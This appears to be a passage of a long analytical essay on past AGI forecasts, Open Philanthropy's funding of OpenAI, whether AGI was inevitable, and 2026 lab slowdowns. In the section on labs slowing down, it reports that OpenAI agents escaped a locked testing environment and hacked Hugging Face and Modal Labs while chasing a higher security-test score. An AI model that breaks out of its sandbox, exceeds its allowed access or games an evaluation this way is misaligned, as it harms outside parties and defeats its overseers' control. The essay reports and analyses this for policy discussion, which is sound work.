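By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the most expensive run so far was above $35 million but still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure. In 2022, Cotra had become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025. Labs don't publish what individual runs cost, so the final comparison depends on outside estimates. In proportional terms, any run that cost more than about $190 million is closer to Cotra's forecast than to the superforecasters'.

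Cotra did worse on algorithms. She assumed the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. The superforecasters' answers implied a halving time of 1.6 years, though only for image recognition. Hadshar cites an Epoch estimate of nine months from past data. If algorithms kept improving that fast, training would become affordable sooner than Cotra's model implied.

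The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, is a cleaner test because the result is public. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In the discussion of his December 2025 post, Yudkowsky put the superforecasters' figure at 1%, lower than the institute's own number.

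Yudkowsky had made his own prediction about the Olympiad in a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose judgement Cotra drew on in her report. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the terms, with Christiano giving less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. They required more than a gold medal, since the AI also had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Yudkowsky came closest of the four, but his bet didn't commit him to thinking gold was likely. His advantage over Christiano is about two to one on a single event, which is weak evidence that he understood AI progress better. The 2025 systems all failed the hardest problem, but several systems got full marks in July 2026, according to *hurtling through 2026*.

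The superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad was part of a pattern. The tournament also asked about three standard AI tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. Across these and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's three advisers in 2016, found much the same in a 2021–2023 experiment funded by Open Philanthropy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly scores would rise. The machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave the most realistic ranges.

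The errors were not all in the same direction. Forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The person who scored them doubted whether all of these measures were relevant. The measure of computing power, for example, was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI.

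| Question | Superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament experts, 2022 | Open Philanthropy's circle | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $35 million by 2024 | Closer to Cotra's figure | $1 billion by 2025 (Cotra, 2020) | None known | Above $35 million by 2023 |
| AI gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Below 8% (Christiano) | Above 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
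| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | About 8% that training is affordable (Cotra's model) | None known | Open |

On these questions, the people around Open Philanthropy did better than the superforecasters, and Yudkowsky did somewhat better than Christiano on the one question where both gave numbers. This is weak evidence about AGI, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that have come due and their beliefs about long-term risks. Across all 38, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

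Nobody in 2016 or 2020 made forecasts about the measure of progress that people now cite most. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in about three years. That pace is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' view of AI in 2022. But a system that can finish a 16-hour task half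 the time may still be a long way from doing nearly all intellectual work.

### Where AGI forecasts stand now

Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they once did, but they still disagree by decades. In late July 2026, the median forecasts in Metaculus's list of AGI questions were October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) set a higher bar, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree that such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts therefore give roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it arrives by 2050. Elsewhere the institute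 has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project's timelines are among the earlier ones. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives that year. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a member of the project said that 2027 had been a plausible date and roughly the most likely one, but never a confident prediction. The most likely year can come well before the median, because the later years together may hold more than half the probability. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the project's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can handle was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

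Karnofsky has changed his mind more than most. A reply in the same discussion is evidently his, since the writer says he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 and gives Karnofsky's forecasts as his own. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, whereas in 2021 his median was 2060, so his median has moved almost 30 years earlier in four years. He accepts that people could fairly call his old timelines bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. Matthew Barnett, who uses Cotra's definition, still has a median of around 2045 and thinks her forecast of 2050 was reasonable. Karnofsky and Barnett probably differ partly over how quickly AI would speed up economic growth, which Cotra's definition requires and Karnofsky's does not.

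### What an early arrival would prove

AGI arriving by 2030 would vindicate people with short timelines less than it might seem.

Take two forecasters who each think that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. One said in 2017 that the median was 2034, which was 17 years away. The other said in 2020 that it was 2050, 30 years away. The chance that AGI has still not arrived halves every 17 years for the first forecaster and every 30 years for the second. So their chances of AGI by 2030 are:

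- First forecaster: 1 − 2^(−13/17), or about 41%.
- Second forecaster: 1 − 2^(−10/30), or about 21%.

The first forecaster gave AGI by 2030 about twice the probability that the second did. If AGI comes by then, an observer who had trusted both equally should trust the first about twice as much, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the second had the better model and was unlucky.

The first forecaster put about 31 of their 41 percentage points on years up to 2026, and AGI didn't arrive in those years. That leaves about 10 points for the years from now to 2030, compared with about 8 for the second forecaster. If AGI arrived in that period, the whole record, including the years without AGI, would favour the first forecaster by only about 1.4 to one.

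This simplifies the real forecasts, because people usually give the next few years a lower probability than the years around their median. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that training would be affordable by 2030, compared with the second forecaster's 21%. An early arrival could therefore count against her by more than two to one, unless the 2017 curves were also low in their early years. It would count far more heavily against the tournament's superforecasters, who gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance.

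Yudkowsky's record is harder to judge because he mostly avoided giving dates. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, but he said at the time that the bet wasn't very serious. He describes his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", followed by a judgement that her timelines were too long. That judgement looks good so far. But saying that a date is too late is less risky than giving a better one, and Karnofsky says he knows of very few people who contradicted his forecasts with comparably specific ones that now look more accurate.

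### Did the forecasts control the money?

Yudkowsky's December 2025 charge is mainly about which beliefs controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He argues that long timelines did, together with the belief that the chance of AI ruining everything was below 10%. His main example of the second belief is a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, that put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view, and that views like these would decide whether it funded his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To change his mind, he wants evidence that people with shorter timelines and higher estimates of risk controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT. He says that dissent inside Open Philanthropy would not be enough.

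Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that, in his view, most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had instead targeted cases in which AGI came within 30 years and the risk was above 10%. Many staff thought they could make the most difference in those cases. He says their grants would have been completely different if they had chosen them by assuming long timelines and low risk. He did not offer a count of grants to support this impression.

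His argument doesn't require anyone's median timeline to have been short. Suppose a safety grant does ten times as much good if AGI comes within 20 years as if it comes later, when other people will have had time to work on the problem. At a 10% chance of early arrival, the early case contributes 1 unit of expected good (10% of 10) and the late case 0.9 (90% of 1). A funder who expects AGI in 40 years should therefore still choose grants mainly for the early case.

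But raising the chance of early arrival to 50% increases the total from 1.9 units to 5.5. The funder would choose the same kind of grants, but would have reason to give AI far more money compared with other causes. So Shlegeris could be right about what Open Philanthropy funded even if Yudkowsky is right that its timelines led it to spend less.

Karnofsky disputes the second point as well. He says he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action. In his experience, people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted to maximise the amount given away. He doesn't wish he had listened to them, even assuming that AGI is now only a year away. He compares himself to a trader who can decide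 whether to buy or sell a share without a full forecast of its price. The comparison fits many decisions, but it also makes it hard to count any forecasting error as a grantmaking mistake.

Yudkowsky replies that a funder's beliefs shape the work even when nobody intends it. He thinks that if grantmakers tell researchers AGI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, they will attract researchers who agree, and the others will learn what not to say. He believes the resulting papers tend to do more harm than good. He also suspected that professional forecasters had given Open Philanthropy the cautious forecasts it wanted. He pointed to a contest for criticism of Open Philanthropy's views, in which he says all the prize money went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk.

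The training-cost forecasts count against the suspicion that superforecasters were trying to please Open Philanthropy. If they had been, their figure should have been close to Cotra's $1 billion, but it was $35 million. Yudkowsky replied that a funder might quietly prefer critics who are more cautious than it is. Another commenter pointed out that one could just as easily argue the reverse, since a funder might want outsiders to be more extreme so that it looks moderate. Reasoning that fits either result is little reason to believe the suspicion, and Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should give more weight to the possibility that the superforecasters were honest but worse at predicting AI than Open Philanthropy.

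His own institute, MIRI, is the best case for his claim about control, but timelines may not explain why its grant was small. One commenter recalls Open Philanthropy writing that it could have given MIRI anywhere from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest figure partly because of the signal it would send. The same commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. If so, concern about reputation kept the grant small, regardless of anyone's timelines.

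Almost everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Yudkowsky was competing for the money, Karnofsky was in charge of it, and several others worked with Open Philanthropy or received its grants. But there are documents about the OpenAI grant from the time it was made.

### What moved the OpenAI grant

The two reports that Yudkowsky cites, Cotra's 2020 draft and Carlsmith's 2021 report, came too late to influence the March 2017 grant. They may have affected later decisions, including those about MIRI.

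Open Philanthropy's timeline in 2017 was Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036. His 2016 post and the grant page both relied on the chance that AGI would arrive early, which fits his recollection that he planned for that possibility. A funder who was sure AGI was 30 years away would have had little reason to pay so much for a close relationship with one young lab.

Yudkowsky would not count this as an answer, since he asked for people whose median was short. But the documents show that the possibility of early AGI helped persuade Open Philanthropy to grant $30 million despite a long median. A shorter median would have strengthened that argument, which makes long timelines a poor explanation for the grant.

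His charge about risk might matter more. Someone who thought AGI would almost certainly kill everyone might refuse to help any lab build it, however soon it was coming. The evidence of what Open Philanthropy's leaders believed about risk is more limited. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, and he now says this was his view for most of the period. A commenter with some inside knowledge says "~10% utter AI ruin" was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's position around 2020. Neither statement dates from 2017, and a range from 10% to 90% could support almost any decision about OpenAI.

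## Was AGI going to be built whatever they did?

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that he had been wondering whether anyone could prevent people from building AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since AI was coming regardless, he thought it would be better if Google were not the first to build it. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's lawsuit.

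Altman gave no argument for his answer. But he did not think governments were powerless, since he promised the lab would support all regulation. A month later, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he planned to publish a letter about the constraints the world needed for safety, but only after the lab was under way. He seems to have believed that people could constrain AI but not prevent it.

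Other founders made the same assumption, usually without stating it. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create one. That goal makes sense only if someone else could build AGI without OpenAI.

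Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave AI to "authoritarian powers". He wrote this five years after founding the company, so it is weaker evidence of his original reasoning than an email from 2021 would be. The rivals he worried about were also states, whereas Altman was worried about a company.

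Open Philanthropy needed to assume much less. OpenAI already existed and had large pledges when Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million, so the funder's staff only had to believe that the lab would continue without the grant.

### Three claims that people call "inevitable"

Someone who calls AGI inevitable may mean any of these:

- Someone will build AGI eventually.
- AGI will arrive at about the same date whatever any one person, company or funder does.
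- No coordinated effort by labs or governments could delay AGI or change how people build it.

Altman asserts in his email that someone will build AGI eventually, but that isn't enough to justify founding a lab. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2060 if a group of worried founders stayed out of the field, and in 2045 if they started a lab. They would be right that it was coming anyway, but they would still have taken 15 years away from everyone trying to make it safe. So they also need to believe that their lab will barely change the date, or that it will do enough good to make up for the lost time.

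The early backers also need a view about coordination. If the same money, talent and reputation could have won a delay or better safety rules, building a lab may have been the wrong use of them.

Every lab could be right that its own leaving would change nothing, even though all of them leaving would change a great deal. The two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose ten equal labs hire from the same pool of researchers. If one closes, the other nine hire its staff and AGI arrives at nearly the same time. If all ten agree to wait a year, it arrives about a year later.

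The claim about the date also conflicts with the reason for founding a lab, which was to have influence. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top": set an example of safe practice that other labs feel pressure to copy. He admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A lab too small to affect the date will probably struggle to affect anything else. One founder of the backed labs no longer claims that they had no effect on the date, and the next section covers how far they brought AGI forward.

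### Why it looked inevitable in 2015

The founders had good evidence that other companies were pursuing AI too. When OpenAI was ten weeks old, Brockman sent Musk a list of what its competitors were paying. One recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. A candidate already at Facebook was earning $800,000, and Apple was offering people $550,000, presumably plus shares. If OpenAI had never existed, most of these researchers would have worked on AI for someone else.

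But high pay also suggests that the researchers were scarce. In the same week, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", that top people produce such ideas, and that large computer clusters mattered less. If he was right, a few dozen researchers had a lot of influence over when AGI would be built, and Altman was proposing to bring many of them together to build it.

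AI is valuable to companies and armies, so each has a reason to continue if another stops. The blogger Scott Alexander used this to argue against trying to slow AI at all. He thought pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would build AGI first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives the standard reply, that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks technology develops where there is money to be made, and regulation affects which uses of it are profitable. That is a good answer for companies under one government, but a poor one for two rival states, since neither can regulate the other.

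The falling cost of computation is the best argument that someone will build AGI eventually. Under the assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, cheaper computation and better algorithms would together cut the cost of a given training run to about a quarter every two and a half years. After twelve and a half years, a run that once cost $1 billion would cost about $1 million, so a ban that at first had to restrain a handful of rich companies would eventually have to restrain thousands of small ones.

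This makes a permanent ban hard to imagine, but a delay could still be worthwhile. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), Katja Grace, who ran the 2016 survey of AI researchers, writes that people often assume that if nobody can stall AI forever, nobody can stall it even briefly.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace published her essay three weeks after ChatGPT came out. She had the impression that people worried about extinction had long dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI, though she admitted that she had seen only part of a large community. As she saw it, they were willing to try to design a safe superhuman machine but thought it naive to ask people not to build a dangerous one. She had no firm view on which measures for slowing AI would work, but she objected that people had dismissed them all without much thought.

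She argues that societies often forgo valuable technologies, or slow them down, because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include:

- **Vaccines.** American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- **Genetic engineering.** Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, agreed to a moratorium and then to guidelines that prohibited some experiments.
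- **Human cloning and gene editing.** Many countries barely pursue either, without any explicit agreement between them. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.
- **Energy and climate.** Nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering have all advanced more slowly than they could have.

Penicillin was slow to be developed even though nobody was trying to hold it back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. If it took 11 years for anyone to start seriously developing such a valuable drug, then demand alone does not determine when a technology is developed, and a few people's choices can matter a great deal.

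These cases are good evidence that a coordinated effort could delay AGI. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could prevent it for good, since most of them involve slower progress or a temporary halt. Rivalry was also milder in most of them. No company was making a fortune from human cloning, and military leaders did not think strep A vaccines would decide a war. Fracking is closer to AI commercially, and its record is mixed. France banned it in 2011, but American companies carried on.

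Grace's strongest reply to the worry about rivals is that coordination doesn't always need a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody gains by it. If AI is dangerous enough to be bad for whoever builds it, spreading accurate information could be much of what's needed to stop people from building it. But a company that thinks the risk is small, or that it will fall mostly on other people, still has a reason to continue.

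### How the belief can make itself true

If every group that could build AGI believes it is coming anyway, each has a reason to try to build it first, and each attempt gives the others more evidence for that belief. Grace's essay uses a simple game to show how this can happen.

Two players each choose whether to build or to pass. In an ordinary arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. If building were certain to destroy everything, passing would be better whatever the other did. Grace also considers a case in between, in which there is a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, costing each player ten units, and otherwise the arms race plays out as usual. Each player's average result is:

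| | The other player passes | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice now is to copy the other player, so each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *q* is the probability that the other player will build, passing loses 10*q* on average and building loses 1 + 5*q*. Building is therefore better when *q* is above 20%. Two players who each put *q* at 25% will both build, as each feared the other would. If each had put it at 15%, with the same technology and the same danger, both would have passed and lost nothing.

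The result depends on how large the danger is. If *p* is the chance of destruction, building alone has a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is positive until *p* reaches 45%. Below that level, the players are in an ordinary arms race, where they build regardless of what they expect others to do. Many of the early backers gave much lower odds of disaster, and around 2020 Open Philanthropy's view was apparently close to 10%. But Grace invented these payoffs, and she points out that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, expectations start to matter when *p* is about 8%.

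In a more detailed model, she lets each player divide effort between speed and safety. She gives unsafe AGI only a 7% chance of causing doom and has the opponent put all its effort into speed. The best response is still to work entirely on safety, because she assumes that half the benefit of one player's safety research goes to the other. She concludes only that the intuition in favour of racing is unreliable, and doesn't claim that these numbers match the real world.

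OpenAI's early emails show how expectations about competitors can rise. In February 2016 Musk told his co-founders that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible advice in a normal business, but if the players in Grace's game follow it, they will build when they could both have passed. Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project should have been a warning, because physicists urged the United States to start work on an atomic bomb out of fear of a German one, and Germany never came close to building one.

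Competition also began at once. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's staff, and asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later reported that everyone had got an extra $100,000 the day after the launch. This shows how quickly OpenAI responded to the threat of competition, but Altman was passing on a rumour, so it doesn't show what DeepMind did.

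Grace acknowledges that the objection has a limit, because a player who knows that the other is building does worse by passing. OpenAI's founders had a real competitor in 2015, when DeepMind was already at work with Google's money. Changing their own minds about inevitability would not have stopped DeepMind. They could have tried talking to it, and Grace recommends combining restraint with communication. In his email, Altman goes from "almost definitely not" to proposing a new lab within two sentences, and he doesn't mention approaching Google or DeepMind about a joint limit.

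Critics make the same objection to Anthropic today. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Anthropic leads others to race too, as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices far from adequate, so he doesn't think that spreading them makes up for the added racing.

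### What happened when the labs tried to slow down

This argument was mostly theoretical for more than a decade, because no leading lab visibly tried to slow down until 2026.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a security test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

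On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the idea, saying that progress might become so fast that the world would "need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories weren't asking for a slowdown yet, but they would have had little reason to ask for tools for slowing development if they thought coordination was impossible.

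The labs then took several steps on their own:

| When | Lab | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| November | Anthropic | Announced a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones |

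*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause. The pause was short, lasting two weeks for one kind of training according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the 14-day wait.

These pauses show that a lab can stop for a while and survive, but they are poor evidence about whether one lab can change the date of AGI. By recent estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, so even if Anthropic's six-week pause delayed all its work by six weeks, it would lose about a third of one doubling. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report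 *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and both labs said they meant to slow their work, not stop it.

OpenAI's complaint about its September pause supports the view that one lab can't do much alone. The company said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). But the newsletter writer Alberto thinks that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If he is right, either of them can affect when AGI is built much more than one of ten equal labs could.

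Nothing that happened in 2026 tests whether someone will eventually build AGI, since a few weeks' delay is compatible with any answer. But Altman now draws a different conclusion than he did in 2015. In an essay of 30 November, he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. In 2015 he had argued that since someone would build AI, it might as well be his group. By that reasoning, if OpenAI refused to build superintelligence, someone else would build it, so the new promise can protect humanity only if the other labs keep it too. OpenAI has not yet had to give anything up to keep the promise. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the two men did not say who would check that labs kept to the limits,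 or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

The best evidence on coordination comes from the response to Amodei's September essay. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but was more capable could cause catastrophic damage. "We must slow the pace," he wrote, and proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

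Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, and OpenAI promised to let in evaluators as well. By mid-October, six researchers from METR, the testing organisation, were working with such access at Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk's support was limited: he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

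Governments were less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and said later in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (September 2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had warned that some agreements between companies face legal obstacles and need government support, so the labs could let evaluators in without the US government's help but could not do everything they proposed.

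Even so, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House obtained a voluntary accord that recommends outside checks on the labs. So the claim that nobody can shape how labs build AI looks too strong. It is still unclear whether anyone can delay AGI substantially. The main obstacle in 2026 was that the people with the power to impose a delay refused to, but that could change. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, though Trump can veto any bill they pass.

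Amodei's November proposals also suggest that a lab would accept more restraint if its rivals had to accept it too. He wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, four to six times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed wait. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

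Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the first objection is about inevitability. He also thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That is a reason to doubt the value of a delay, but it doesn't show that a delay was impossible. He also leaves out a benefit that he acknowledges elsewhere in the September essay, where he says more time for public debate is surely a good thing, and the public could have used that time in 2023 as well.

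Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Such a pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons for continuing, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. If those two reasons are enough for him, part of the case for Anthropic never depended on someone else building AGI anyway.

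## Did the labs they backed make AI arrive sooner?

Dario Amodei admits that a leading lab speeds up the rest of the field, but people still dispute how much. The usual measure is acceleration, meaning how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of a particular action. Acceleration could be tiny for a $30 million grant and large for the release of ChatGPT, so each action needs its own estimate.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI brought forward the first popular chatbot and the spending that followed. Nobody has measured how much this brought AGI forward, and people who have thought about it guess anywhere from days to years.

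### From new recruits to GPT-3

A new lab speeds up the field only if its staff do something that nobody elsewhere would have done as soon. OpenAI's early researchers could have worked on AI elsewhere, but perhaps not on scaling up language models.

People who worried about AI led much of that work. Amodei helped lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2019 and 2020. In January 2020 he published a paper on "scaling laws" with several colleagues, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, who later founded Anthropic with him. They found that a language model's errors fall predictably as the model, its training text and the computation used in training all grow. Any company that read the paper, including OpenAI's competitors, could therefore estimate how much better a model 100 times larger would be before paying to train it.

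Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser and critic of Anthropic, estimates that within three years Amodei's group increased data 100-fold, network size 1,000-fold and computation 10,000-fold. He thinks no other company was prepared to do this. He also thinks that without the progress up to GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI might then have run out of computing power before training GPT-3. That is plausible, but he is guessing at Microsoft's motives from outside the company.

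The papers affected Google's budget less than one might expect. By Ellen's account, which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, GPT-3 alarmed or excited researchers at other labs. But Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, failed to persuade executives to invest much more in large language models.

Safety researchers also worked on a technique that later went into ChatGPT. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a training method in which people compare an AI system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he wanted to get the basic method working because more ambitious safety methods would need the same machinery.

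Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit or blame for ChatGPT's success. Christiano disagreed, saying that the underlying model had also improved a lot, that ordinary people could now talk to it easily, and that most of them hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked almost as well.

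A few weeks later, Microsoft released a chatbot that became notorious for its hostility to users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not commercially viable, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

### What ChatGPT did to Google and Microsoft

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams to speed up AI development, the New York Times reported (cited in City AM, *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*). He later put more resources into AI and brought Google's co-founders back to help with products, Business Insider reported in 2024.

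Some of the changes lasted. Pichai said at a 2025 conference that after ChatGPT came out, Google started Gemini, now its main family of models, and merged its two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind (NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). DeepMind's founders had sold their company to Google on conditions meant to keep AGI under independent oversight. Nine years after the sale, ChatGPT pushed DeepMind closer to Google's commercial work. People worried about AI had also helped found OpenAI, the lab that made ChatGPT.

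Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to compete with Google's search business, announcing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and its browser in February 2023. "The race starts today," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the announcement, according to Semafor. Google had a rival chatbot, Bard. Nadella also said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

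Later that year Nadella described his challenge as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). But Google had already reorganised by then, and a company that overestimates a threat can speed up as much as one that judges it correctly.

By late 2025, OpenAI was under pressure from Google, which released Gemini 3 in November. In December, OpenAI declared its own "code red" to improve ChatGPT (Fortune (2025)).

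### What Google already had

None of this shows that Google would have stayed slow without ChatGPT. Its researchers invented the transformer, the network design GPT models use, and published it in 2017. Google also already had an unreleased chatbot, which became famous because a Google engineer thought it was sentient.

Pichai says Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If so, OpenAI gained only a few months on one product. But Pichai also says that the chatbot still had many problems, that people wouldn't have accepted it from Google, and that ChatGPT excited him because "the window had shifted". Since Google's launch became acceptable only because of ChatGPT, we can't infer from it what Google would have done otherwise. Pichai also had an obvious interest in making the gap look small, since the interviewer had just reminded him that a little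 company had overtaken Google.

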